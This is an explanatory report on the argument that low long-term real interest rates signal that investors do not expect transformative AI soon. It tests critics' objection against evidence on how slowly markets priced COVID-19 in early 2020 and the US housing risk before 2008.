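# What the COVID-19 and housing crashes teach about reading interest rates as evidence on transformative AI

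## The argument from interest rates, and the objection from past crashes

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of its arrival come from surveys of researchers or from trends in computing power. In a January 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, proposed another kind of evidence, the interest rates at which governments borrow for thirty years or more. If investors expected AI to multiply incomes or wipe out humanity within that time, they would have little reason to save, and governments would have to pay far higher rates to borrow. But rates were low. They inferred that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, and that people who did expect it should probably reconsider.

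In the comments under the essay, critics questioned whether investors' calm about AI should count for much, since investors had been slow to react to COVID-19 in early 2020 and slower still to see the danger in American housing before 2008.

### Real interest rates and the Ramsey rule

A lender who earns 5% a year while prices rise by 3% can buy only about 2% more at the end of the year. That 2% is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Economists have to estimate it for ordinary bonds because nobody knows what inflation will be. The US government raises the payments on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) in line with consumer prices, so the yield that buyers and sellers set on these bonds is already a real interest rate. This measure is imperfect because some TIPS are hard to trade and investors want extra return for various risks, but Chow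 and colleagues preferred it to the older practice of estimating expected inflation with a statistical model.

The essay contains a single equation, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate over the same period. The rate ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future, whether from impatience or because they may not live to see it. The parameter σ (sigma) measures how much people dislike their standard of living varying from year to year.

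The rule describes the choice between spending a dollar today and lending it to spend the dollar plus interest next year. Next year's money is worth less to the dollar's owner because she is impatient and might die (ρ), and because she expects to be richer by then, so an extra dollar will do less for her (σg). The interest rate has to make up for both. If it were lower, everyone would want to borrow and nobody to lend, and the shortage of lenders would push it up. If an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−σ) to her when she consumes c, and her consumption grows to c·e^g next year, she is indifferent between spending and lending when c^(−σ) = e^(r−ρ) · (c·e^g)^(−σ). The c terms cancel, leaving r = ρ + σg.

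Chow and colleagues take σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01. With growth of 2% a year, roughly the norm in rich countries, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. For a world with transformative AI, they use the researcher Tom Davidson's definition of "explosive growth", which is growth of at least 30% a year. If everyone were certain that 30% growth was coming, the real rate would be 1% + 30% = 31%. In the data Chow and colleagues collected for the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, real rates had never gone above 5%.

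A higher perceived risk of extinction also raises interest rates, through ρ. The essay gives the example of a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be gone in a year. At an interest rate of zero, she can borrow $10 today and expect to repay $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay. Borrowing remains a bargain for her until the rate reaches 100%, when she would owe $20 with a 50% chance of having to pay it. This argument applies only to extinction, because people who expect to survive a catastrophe save more as a precaution, which lowers rates.

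The argument relies on bonds, though most commentary on AI and markets is about shares, because the prospect of either rapid growth or extinction pushes real interest rates up. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth could move them either way, because it would raise both profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them.

### The 2023 calibration

Because the date of transformative AI is uncertain, the essay also includes a small model in which it has some chance of arriving each year. Until it arrives, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. When it arrives, there is an 85% chance that the AI is "aligned", or acts in line with human values, and growth jumps to 30%. There is a 15% chance that it is unaligned and humanity dies out. The yearly chances come from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which compares trends in computing power with an estimate of the computation a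 human brain performs. Her 2022 update put the median arrival at 2040. After smoothing, the chance of arrival is 2% a year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052.

The model gives a real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and a 30-year rate of 5.9% under Cotra's timeline. The actual 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

Even without AI, the model predicts too high a rate (2.8%, against an actual 1.6%). This is a known fault of models this simple, so Chow and colleagues ask readers to look at the differences between scenarios and ignore the levels. The last column below therefore adds each predicted rise to the actual rate at the end of 2022. This assumes that investors at the time gave transformative AI no weight.

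| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate | Rise added to the actual 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6% |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points | 2.1% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points | 2.7% |
| Cotra's timeline (about 45% by 2043) | 3.1 points | 4.7% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points | 8.1% |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points | 14.6% |

In the model, a forecast that makes transformative AI more likely than not by 2052 raises interest rates by only about three percentage points. Suppose that any transformative AI would be unaligned and kill everyone. A bond that matures in 2052 is then worth something only if no such AI has arrived, which has a 37% chance under Cotra's yearly figures. Investors would therefore pay 37% of the ordinary price. Spread over thirty years, that discount is worth about 3.4% a year, and compounding it with the model's 2.8% gives 6.3%, the figure the essay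 reports for this case. If all transformative AI were aligned, the rate would still be 5.8%, because a bond payment is worth almost nothing to people whose incomes are growing by 30% a year.

So the real rate rises by roughly the yearly probability that transformative AI arrives. A 50% chance of arrival within five years is about 13% a year, and a 50% chance within ten years is about 7% a year. These figures are close to those in the last two rows of the table.

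That rule of thumb also shows that the test is poor at detecting lower probabilities of transformative AI. A 10% chance by 2043 is an alarming forecast by most standards, yet it would move the 30-year rate by only half a point. During 2022 alone that rate rose by two points, from −0.4% to 1.6%, which the authors attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Nobody could separate a half-point effect of AI from those other causes. In a podcast interview recorded in March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin conceded that it would be hard to infer a forecast of 5% growth from interest rates. With the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, he still thought investors were not expecting 30% growth within a decade or two.

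In this report, "market silence" means the gap between long-term real rates and the much higher level that a high chance of near-term transformative AI would imply. The table shows that this gap is very large for someone who expects transformative AI within five years, and close to zero for someone who gives it a 10% chance over twenty years.

### From low rates to a forecast

Chow and colleagues use the efficient market hypothesis to draw a conclusion about AI from the lack of a market signal. According to the hypothesis, prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically, because anyone who spots a price that is too low will buy until it no longer is. Prices can still be wrong, and usually are, but under the hypothesis nobody can tell from public information whether they are too high or too low.

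The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test this claim by itself, because showing that a price is wrong requires a theory of what the right price would be. When the actual price differs from the theoretical one, either investors are wrong or the theory is. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Here it leaves three possible explanations for why the 30-year rate was 1.6% rather than 5% or 15%: investors weighed the evidence on AI and found it weak, they failed to weigh it, or the Ramsey rule is a poor guide to how AI affects interest rates. Critics who say that share prices fell too late in 2020 face the same problem, because they are claiming to know what shares were worth before the fall.

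The argument has two steps. The first goes from low interest rates to the conclusion that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. This holds only if such an expectation would raise rates (the rate premise). The second goes from investors' expectations to the conclusion that other people should think transformative AI is less likely to come soon. This holds only if investors would have noticed good evidence that it was coming and acted on that evidence (the noticing premise).

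Since the essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have worked mostly on the rate premise. In the essay they supported it with charts from four countries, in which higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. They acknowledged that this was only a correlation and that the periods overlapped. Ten months later, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) added forecasters' inflation expectations from 89 countries and used patents as a source of surprise changes in expected growth. It concluded that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. By December 2024 the paper's title had "real interest rates" in place of "asset pricing". The abstract of that version, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), repeats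 the causal claim.

There is less evidence on extinction, so the argument relies on studies of individuals who learn something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the mechanism, but they cannot show how large its effect would be across a whole economy.

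Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) describe the latest version of the paper, dated June 2026, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* In that version, growth and extinction risk still both raise rates, but if AI makes people less sure of their future incomes, they may save more as a precaution, and this may lower rates. An appendix lists models in which faster growth can leave real yields flat or falling, including some with short-sighted consumers and some in which growth brings new kinds of goods. The 2023 essay had claimed that rates would rise "under every mainstream economic model", so this is a modest retreat, but the thesis survives. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in a Brookings paper on interest rates, summarise it in much the same terms as in 2023. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes the 2026 version as finding a large effect on interest rates and an ambiguous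 one on the extra return that shares earn over safe bonds.

Other economists reject the premise that transformative AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. Caleb Maresca has built a model in which AI speeds up growth and safe interest rates fall; its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

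Past crashes have no bearing on the rate premise, which is about how much people save when they expect to become rich or to die. Suppose the critics are right about 2020, and investors ignored a month of plain evidence that a pandemic was coming. That would show that a large public risk can go unpriced for a month, but not how expecting wealth or death affects saving. If Maresca is right, real rates could stay low even if every bond trader expected transformative AI by 2030, and studying the 2008 crash would not reveal that the premise was wrong.

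COVID-19 and the housing crash are therefore evidence about the noticing premise alone, and a critic who cites them can still accept the Ramsey rule in full. But doubts about the two premises compound. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and thinks they are independent, can be only 64% sure that the argument is sound.

### The objection

The essay itself offers two explanations for low interest rates, longer timelines to transformative AI or an inefficient market, and adds that anyone who prefers the second should bet on rates rising. Several commenters chose the inefficient-market explanation.

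One commenter argued that a price can reflect only what traders have thought about. The commenter suggested that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no views on how AI timelines affect interest rates, or at most a few from traders with far too little money to move the price. On this view, low rates show that traders haven't considered AI timelines, and are not evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

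Another commenter cited COVID-19 as a precedent. Markets had seemed to react too slowly to it, even though a viral pandemic is a far more familiar idea than unaligned AI. Prominent people had been warning of a pandemic for decades, history offered plenty of examples, and anyone could follow the case counts daily. If investors still reacted too slowly, they are unlikely to do better with an unprecedented danger that has no equivalent of case counts.

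The housing crash came up through *The Big Short*, the film about a handful of investors who bet against American mortgages before 2008. A commenter who invested and expected transformative AI soon feared that people who shared this view would remain too small a minority to move prices until the very end. The film is weak evidence for so strong a claim, because prices did correct, years late, and the investors made money. The housing case can support a long repricing delay, the time between public evidence that justifies a price change and the change itself, but not a delay that never ends.

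One defender of the essay replied in the same discussion that it hardly matters whether traders have a probability of transformative AI in mind. If the true probability is high, the defender argued, traders are missing out on profits, and people with a lot to gain look for probabilities that everyone else has ignored. Others disputed the facts about COVID-19 and said that share prices had fallen about when the evidence justified it.

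Even if the critics are right about the COVID-19 and housing crashes, they are reasoning about AI by analogy, and four differences between AI and those cases could invalidate the analogy or strengthen it.

The most obvious difference is speed. COVID-19 went from a local outbreak to a global shutdown in about three months, and the delay in investors' reaction that critics point to lasted weeks. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost four years ago. If investors were only weeks late, they would have reacted by now, unless the evidence that should have moved them is only weeks old. The housing crash is a closer match in speed.

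Forecasts of transformative AI are also harder to check than forecasts of the two crashes were. Infections and missed mortgage payments are counted and published, so an investor who doubted the pessimists in January could check the figures in February. There is no similar running count for a forecast of 30% growth or of extinction. AI systems keep improving, but people who agree on how much they have improved still disagree about whether faster economic growth will follow. This mostly helps the critics, because investors' mistakes can last longer when no statistic reveals them, though it also makes it a little harder to claim that investors missed plain evidence.

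The payoffs also differ, because investors who foresaw the 2008 crash could still spend their profits afterward. Someone who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to collect, and universal abundance would pay off a correct bet when money is least useful. In either case, the investor can profit only if other investors come to share their view well before the event. This weakens the incentive the defenders rely on, especially for people who expect AI to arrive suddenly.

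The last difference is in the available trades. In early 2020 a worried investor could buy options that would pay out if share prices fell within weeks. Before 2008 pessimists could buy credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a regular premium and is paid if a bond or loan defaults. For AI, Chow and colleagues suggest betting against long-term government bonds, a position that may take years to pay off and loses money whenever rates fall for an unrelated reason. One commenter said that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read the forums where these arguments circulate. Another replied that nobody there makes interest rate bets that might take years to pay off, at least not with the firm's money, and that a trader who wanted to would have to leave and find a backer with hundreds of millions of dollars.

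## COVID-19 in early 2020: a delay of weeks

American share prices reached a record high in February 2020 and lost about a third of their value over the next five weeks. Critics of the interest-rate argument say that investors ignored clear warnings for a month before the fall. Whether this is true depends partly on which event counts as the warning. The table lists the main dates, with share prices measured by the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies.

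| Date in 2020 | Event | Distance from the first large fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Chinese health authorities confirm that the virus passes between people | 35 days before |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown | 32 days before |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international public health emergency | 25 days before |
| 19 February | The S&P 500 closes at a record of about 3,386 | 5 days before |
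| 21–23 February | Italy discovers an outbreak, reports its first deaths and locks down almost 50,000 people | One trading day before |
| 24 February | First large fall in the S&P 500 | – |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 16 days after |
| 23 March | The S&P 500 reaches its low, about a third below the peak | 28 days after |

The size of the total fall is approximate. Vasileiou (2021), in *Efficient Markets Hypothesis in the Time of COVID-19*, reports returns for separate stretches of early 2020, and these compound to a loss of 33% between 21 February and 23 March. The loss from the peak two days earlier was slightly larger. (One of his figures, a fall of 17.87% between 24 February and 10 March, doesn't fit the others, which imply about 13.7%.)

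The delay is 32 days if measured from the Wuhan lockdown and 25 days if measured from the WHO's declaration. The Wuhan lockdown was strong evidence that something was badly wrong, since governments don't close a city of millions over a minor illness. If measured from the events in Italy, there is hardly any delay. The first deaths there came on a Saturday, Italy's lockdown began on the Sunday, and share prices fell on the Monday.

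Each of these starting points depends on a judgment about when investors should have expected a lockdown at home. Counting from 23 January assumes that the lockdown in China was reason enough for investors in New York to expect one, while counting from 22 February assumes that they had no good reason to expect one before then.

### The case that investors ignored the evidence

Vasileiou, a finance researcher at the University of the Aegean, compared the S&P 500's movements with the news. The index rose by 1.32% between 2 and 29 January, and by another 1.97% between 30 January, the day of the WHO's declaration, and 21 February. He thinks the size of the daily swings is even more revealing. If investors had been arguing about whether a pandemic was coming, prices should have fluctuated sharply as opinion shifted. But the standard deviation of daily returns was 0.66% in the first period and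 0.82% in the second, compared with 0.79% in 2019, an unusually good year for shares.

He also argues that investors had no good reason to expect the virus to stay in China. Airlines were operating more than 160,000 flights a day. Hundreds of thousands of people had flown directly from China to the US before travel restrictions took effect on 2 February, and American health officials had already reported cases.

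Vasileiou's argument runs into the joint-hypothesis problem, because it requires a view of what shares should have been worth. He describes how an investor would weigh scenarios by their probabilities but never puts numbers on them. If investors had seen a 10% chance on 21 February of a pandemic that would cut share prices by a third, they would have paid about 3% less for shares than if they had seen no such risk. Daily swings of 0.82% add up to about that much over sixteen trading days, the length of his second period, so nobody could have seen the difference in the index. A 50% chance would have lowered prices by about 17%, which would have been obvious. We can therefore infer from the index that investors did not think a catastrophic pandemic was likely, but not whether they gave it a 10% chance or none. Nor can we infer from the 30-year real rate whether investors give transformative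 AI by 2043 a 10% chance or none.

Vasileiou's statistical test doesn't help his case much either. He counted "runs", unbroken sequences of rises or falls, over the 83 trading days from 2 January to 30 April. Random prices would have produced about 42 runs. He found 56, a difference unlikely to be chance, and concluded that the market was not always efficient. But if investors absorb bad news slowly, prices drift down day after day, which produces fewer, longer runs. The excess he found means that prices kept reversing. The sample also includes the violent swings of March and April, so the test provides little evidence about February.

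Option prices are better evidence that investors were complacent. The VIX, an index calculated from them, measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days, expressed as a yearly rate. On 19 February it closed at around 14, well below its historical average of 20, according to *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic*, a Tuck School of Business commentary by the finance professor Ing-Haw Cheng. That corresponds to an expected swing of about 4% over a month (14 divided by the square root of 12), or a variance of 0.0016. A probability p that the index would fall by a third adds about p × (1/3)² = 0.11p to the variance. So even if investors had expected nothing else to move share prices that month, p was at most about 1.5%.

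This result is much stronger than any the index itself can give, but it covers only the following 30 days. An investor who expected trouble in the summer would not have affected it.

Cheng (2020), in *Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied VIX futures, contracts whose value depends on the index's level at a later date. He compared their prices with statistical forecasts that used only the data available on each day, which avoids hindsight bias. The futures were too cheap relative to these forecasts in late February and early March. In the published version, Cheng found that they stayed too cheap until mid-April, and trading on the gap would have made money.

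VIX futures also make the joint-hypothesis problem less severe. Shares are claims on decades of profits, so their value on a given day is open to dispute, whereas a VIX future settles within weeks or months at a published number. Cheng's result still depends on his forecasting model. The mispricing he found began at about the time of the crash, so critics can use it to show that investors were slow to accept how bad things would get once the virus had reached Europe, but not that they ignored the news from Wuhan in January. Cheng also described the episode as a vivid example of a wider pattern in VIX futures, so the novelty of a pandemic may not have been the cause.

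### What investors had priced before the crash

A stock index can hide a lot of movement in the share prices of individual companies. In *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, Ramelli and Wagner (2020) therefore checked whether shares in American companies that did business with China fell before other shares.

The study covered the non-financial companies in the Russell 3000, an index of nearly the whole American stock market. It measured each company's exposure to China by how often its annual report from 2017 mentioned buying from or selling to the country. The average was about five mentions, with a standard deviation of 13. The study then compared companies within the same industry, allowing for size, profitability and how strongly each share usually moved with the market. It divided early 2020 into three periods: 2 to 17 January, with only scattered reports from Wuhan; 20 January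 to 21 February, after China had confirmed transmission between people; and 24 February to 20 March, after the Italian lockdown.

In the middle period, a company with one standard deviation more exposure to China had returns 1.36% lower than an otherwise similar company. Over the first two periods together, companies with any exposure did 2.27% worse than comparable companies with none. These relative losses were small compared with the losses that followed. The average company in the sample lost 38.81% between 2 January and 20 March, almost all of it after 24 February.

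After that date, exposure to China no longer hurt a company's share price, and on one measure it helped, because the epidemic was receding in China while it spread through Europe and America. Investors turned against companies with large debts or little cash. Consumer services, which include hotels and restaurants, had done no worse than the market until 21 February but then became one of the biggest losers, while food retailers became one of the biggest winners.

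Investors had therefore noticed the virus in January and February and priced it as a disruption to trade with China. On 22 January, United Airlines became the first American company to mention the virus on a conference call with investors, and by 21 February it came up on about 30% of such calls. Share prices did not yet reflect the possibility that Americans would soon stop travelling, eating out and going to work.

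This makes it hard to maintain the most common version of the critics' complaint, that investors weren't paying attention. But it gives the market's defenders only limited support, because investors who can price the first consequence of an event may still miss a much larger one. The same limit applies to the high share prices of AI companies, which some cite as proof that investors have thought about AI. Those prices show that investors expect AI to be profitable, which is a much weaker expectation than economic growth of 30% a year.

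Ramelli and Wagner also found a small effect in the first half of January, before anyone had confirmed that the virus passed between people. In a March 2020 summary, they estimated that about half of the effect of relying on Chinese suppliers, measured up to 21 February, had appeared by mid-January, and they suggested that sophisticated investors were acting on early news from China. A trade agreement signed on 15 January should have helped companies that exported to China, so trade policy does not easily explain the fall. Still, the evidence is suggestive at best, because the effect is so small and early and the estimates changed between versions. An April draft, which measured returns somewhat differently, put the loss for companies with any exposure at 3.70% instead of 2.27%.

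They also warn that any estimate of the delay is uncertain because news of the virus kept arriving. When prices moved on a given day, nobody could tell whether investors were responding to that day's news or catching up with last week's.

Chinese investors had little opportunity to delay. The stock market closed for the Lunar New Year as the Wuhan lockdown began, according to *ESG Performance and Stock Price Volatility in Public Health Crisis*. *COVID-19 and financial market response in China* reports that when the market reopened on 3 February, nearly 3,000 shares fell by the maximum the exchanges allow in a day. That was three weeks before American shares fell. American investors could see the fall in Chinese shares, but they evidently took it as news about China.

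### Treasury yields in January and February

Bonds matter more than shares for the argument about AI, and bond investors seem to have become worried earlier than share investors. When investors fear a slump, they usually buy government bonds, which pushes prices up and yields down.

The US Treasury publishes a yield for each standard maturity, interpolated from a daily yield curve (U.S. Treasury, *Resource Center*). According to Bluestocking's summary of the official series, *Treasury Rate Movements, January 2020* (2020), the 30-year yield fell steadily during January and ended the month at 1.99%, its lowest since early September 2019. The S&P 500, meanwhile, was slightly higher on 29 January than at the start of the year.

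The figures for February are harder to interpret. According to Bluestocking's *Treasury Rate Movements, February 2020* (2020), the gap between the highest and lowest Treasury yields shrank from 0.67 percentage points to 0.60 by 19 February, the day shares peaked, and stayed there for two more days. A narrow gap often means that investors expect a weaker economy, so bond investors may still have been worried while share prices set records. The one-year yield fell by 0.48 percentage points over the month, but that total includes the week of the crash, so it doesn't show how the yield moved in the weeks before.

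These yields also include expected inflation, so they don't show how much of the January fall was in real rates, and other news could have contributed to it. Still, anyone who judged investors' alarm by share prices alone would have missed whatever was moving bond yields. That gives some support to Chow and colleagues' choice to look for expectations about AI in bonds, though in early 2020 investors were pricing the risk of a recession, a familiar danger that bond traders have long practice in assessing.

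### The case that investors waited for good reason

In April 2020 a contributor to an online forum withdrew the criticism that the market had reacted late, after finding a daily timeline of confirmed cases. It showed that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each had ten or more new cases: Japan, South Korea, Italy and Iran. The contributor now thought that investors had been waiting for confirmation that the virus was spreading internationally, and sold as soon as they had it. Marquardt (2021) gives a similar account in *Flashback*, a retrospective in Fortune. On 19 February share prices were still rising on hopes of Chinese government stimulus, but two days later reports of large numbers of cases in several countries had ended hopes of containment.

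Another forum user objected that the possibility of wider spread must have been apparent all along, and asked why the VIX had not reflected it. This is a good objection, because a small chance that a virus will escape should leave share prices roughly where they are but make options more expensive, since options pay out when prices move a lot. The VIX remained low until 20 February. The contributor replied that it was hard to know how much volatility would have been right, and that the Chinese data had been difficult to interpret. Both points are fair, but the market put the chance of a crash within the month at 1.5% at most, and investors who found the data hard to interpret would have put it higher.

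John Rekenthaler, a columnist at the investment research firm Morningstar, defended investors on different grounds. In *Almost nobody knew*, he describes telling friends that if many people had foreseen the shutdowns, they would have sold, and prices would have been lower. His friends pointed out that he could use the same reply against any evidence they produced. He conceded that the argument was convenient, and looked at what professional researchers had published.

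Rekenthaler found almost no warnings. Goldman Sachs had apparently released no research on the coronavirus until 28 February, when the S&P 500 was already down by 11%. His search missed at least one warning, as Marquardt reports that Goldman's Peter Oppenheimer told investors on 21 February that a fall was becoming more likely. Rekenthaler concluded that investors had been "wrong, but rationally wrong". Researchers predict dozens of disasters every year that never happen or do little damage, and no stock market fall within memory had looked like this one.

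Rekenthaler's evidence fits the opposite conclusion at least as well, because a bank that examines the World Cup and overlooks a spreading epidemic has failed to consider the danger rather than judged it small. His argument about false alarms is better. An investor who had sold at every warning of an epidemic over the previous twenty years would have lost money.

On 5 February the economist Scott Sumner noted that many leading experts on infectious disease thought a pandemic likely, but that stock market investors seemed to disagree. He wrote that he had no strong opinion about who was right. In April he wrote on Econlib that keeping his shares suggested he had leaned towards the investors' view. He admitted that he had been wrong, but thought the episode should reduce confidence in efficient markets "only a little bit".

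Sumner thought his belief had been reasonable given the evidence he had. SARS had done little economic damage outside Asia, and the US had only 15 known cases on 20 February. By late February China was bringing its epidemic under control, and he had assumed that richer countries could follow its example. Some did, and in April he predicted that Australia and New Zealand would have almost no transmission by mid-May. The pessimists had also been wrong about some things. In mid-February Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared an article that quoted an anonymous American living in China, who correctly expected a global pandemic but also thought that only a miracle could stop the virus in China, where it was under control soon afterwards.

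February's prices may also have been more accurate than March's. The S&P 500 rose by 30% between 24 March and 30 April, as Vasileiou reports, and by 18 August it had passed its February record. If shares are worth the profits of the next several decades, one terrible year should reduce their value by only a few per cent. But the recovery began with news of a $2 trillion government relief package, which nobody could have counted on in February. The argument also doesn't undermine Cheng's finding, because VIX futures pay out according to how sharply prices move, and the moves were very sharp.

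### Hanson's question

The most persistent critics came from the "rationalists", an online community interested in forecasting and the risks of AI. Several of them had expected a pandemic by early or mid-February, and some had sold shares or bet that prices would fall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the community's founders and a long-standing believer in efficient markets, raised the subject on Twitter on 17 February, two days before the market peaked. By mid-March he had begun to wonder whether investors fail to respond efficiently to some unusual kinds of events.

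When Yudkowsky challenged the efficient market hypothesis in a Twitter thread, Hanson asked him what his better theory was. Everyone agrees that prices are sometimes wrong, but a useful rival theory has to predict when they will be wrong, so that people know when to trust their own judgment over the market's.

*Refactoring EMH*, a forum post written after the crash, attempts an answer. It argues that the efficient market hypothesis seems absurd because, if prices already reflected all public information, even a machine with almost unlimited intelligence could not beat the market by studying public data. The post proposes a weaker rule, that in the long run the cost of analysing public data will equal the extra profit from the analysis. It compares this to cryptocurrency mining, where new miners keep joining until the cost of electricity and equipment equals the gains.

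This rule allows for mistakes when the relevant expertise changes suddenly. Investment firms had spent years hiring people who understood company accounts and geopolitics. In January 2020 epidemiology became the most valuable knowledge in finance, and few of those people knew any. For a short time, amateurs who knew something about epidemics had an advantage. The post's writer had spent a year of an engineering degree simulating the spread of pandemic flu, and sold all their shares at the end of January.

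This is a respectable answer to Hanson because it identifies a class of events in advance. But one reply to the post exposes a gap. The commenter, with no expertise and about five days' thought, had bet successfully on a further fall after the crash began, and could not understand why hedge funds had done worse when they could read the same news and put several people on the subject full time. The scarcity of experts might explain a delay of days, but it is a strained explanation for a delay of a month, during which any large fund could have consulted an epidemiologist. Others in the discussion doubted that a few weeks of prices were much evidence for or against market efficiency.

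Sumner objected that he could not see how knowing about the mistake of 2020 would help him trade in future, since investors might just as easily overreact to the next epidemic. One of his readers said the real challenge to the hypothesis was that a community had used public information to predict better than the market. Another replied that at least one prominent member who was right about this pandemic had been wrong about the previous three. A single success cannot separate skill from luck, so having been right about COVID-19 does not lend much authority to the people who now expect transformative AI soon.

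The post's theory also helps sceptics of the interest-rate argument less than they might hope. It predicts mistakes just after the rules change, before firms have had time to hire the right people. Investment firms have had almost four years since ChatGPT to acquire expertise in AI, and strong financial reasons to do so. The theory can explain low real rates the way it explains February 2020 only if firms still lack some expertise narrower than knowledge of AI, such as an understanding of how explosive growth would affect the price of a thirty-year bond.

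If investors were right to wait for confirmation, then an outsider who deferred to the market on 19 February was also being reasonable, even though a crash began five days later. Low real rates could likewise be a fair summary of today's public evidence on AI, even if that evidence soon changes.

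## US housing risk before 2008: a delay of years

In early 2020 investors were about a month late at most, but critics of the interest-rate argument can point to a much longer delay before the American housing crash. By 2004 economists were publicly debating whether houses were overpriced, yet investors in risky debt stayed calm until the middle of 2007. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) reports that house prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. Mortgage losses led to the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression.

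### How mortgage bonds depended on house prices

A subprime mortgage is, loosely, a home loan to someone with a poor credit record. By one common measure, these loans made up about a quarter of new mortgages in 2005 and 2006 (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009, *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*). Lenders sold many of them to investment banks, which pooled them by the thousand and sold bonds that paid investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments.

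The bank also cut each pool into slices, or "tranches". The lowest slice took the first losses, and each slice above it lost money only after the slices below had lost everything. Rating agencies could therefore give the top slice AAA, their highest rating, even though every loan in the pool was risky.

This protection works only if borrowers default for unrelated reasons. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, and the lower slices absorb the first 20 losses. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than 20 is less than one in a thousand. If the loans all default together or not at all, each loan is just as risky as before, but the top slice loses everything 10% of the time.

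House prices determined which case was closer to the truth. While prices were rising, a borrower who lost her job could sell the house for more than she owed, or refinance. Once the house was worth less than the loan, she could do neither. A slump in one city would affect only a few of the loans in a national pool, but a nationwide fall would trap borrowers across the pool at once.

Banks then pooled the lower slices of many mortgage bonds and sliced those pools again, creating securities called collateralised debt obligations. This did little to spread the risk, because a nationwide fall in prices would hit the lower slices of every pool. The top slices of these second-round securities did much worse than the top slices of the original bonds, as Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) note in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*

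### When investors reacted

In 2004 the economists Jonathan McCarthy and Richard Peach published "Are Home Prices the Next 'Bubble'?" They thought houses were reasonably valued, but the title shows that the suspicion of a bubble was already public. In October 2005 analysts at a large investment bank warned that downgrades of highly rated mortgage bonds could cause disastrous trading losses, even if the bonds never defaulted. Gerardi and colleagues, who call the firm Bank A, say the warning described almost exactly what happened in the summer of 2007.

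House prices peaked in mid-2006. In 2007 the number of subprime borrowers behind on their payments jumped, and the prices of mortgage securities fell. The wider market for risky debt reacted more slowly. The extra yield that investors demanded on low-rated debt over Treasury bonds had dropped to less than half its historical average by 2004, and it stayed low through the first half of 2007.

Measured to the middle of 2007, investors' delay was about three years from the 2004 debate, nearly two years from Bank A's warning, and one year from the peak in house prices. As with COVID-19, its length depends on when the evidence became good enough to act on.

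### What analysts believed

Gerardi and colleagues, all of whom worked in the Federal Reserve System, asked which mistake investors had made. They split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt)

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The term df/dp is how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices, and dp/dt is how fast house prices change. Investors could have been wrong about either.

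To find out whether anyone could have estimated df/dp in early 2005, the economists fitted the industry's models of mortgage default to data that ended in 2004, then fed in the house prices that actually followed. The models predicted a large rise in foreclosures from 2007 onwards, though smaller than the real one. They fell short partly because the industry recorded each loan separately, so a struggling borrower who refinanced twice before losing her house appeared in the data as two successes and one failure. Property records from Massachusetts, which followed owners instead of loans and covered a regional price slump in the early 1990s, gave better predictions.

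The paper also reviews what bank analysts wrote from 2004 to 2006. In August 2005, a firm it calls Bank B assigned probabilities to five house-price scenarios.

| Bank B's scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% |
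| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% |

House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. Bank B had calculated that a meltdown would cost investors 17.1% of the original value of the loans. In 2008, market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on similar loans, so Bank B was about right on the size of the losses and wrong mainly about the probability of a meltdown.

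The meltdown scenario lowers the expected value of each dollar lent by less than one cent if its probability is 5% (0.05 × 17.1), and by about four cents if it is 25%. For the owner of a bottom slice that a meltdown would wipe out, the reduction is five cents per dollar at the lower probability and 25 cents at the higher. Two investors who differed only on this probability could therefore disagree a great deal about the value of the riskiest bonds.

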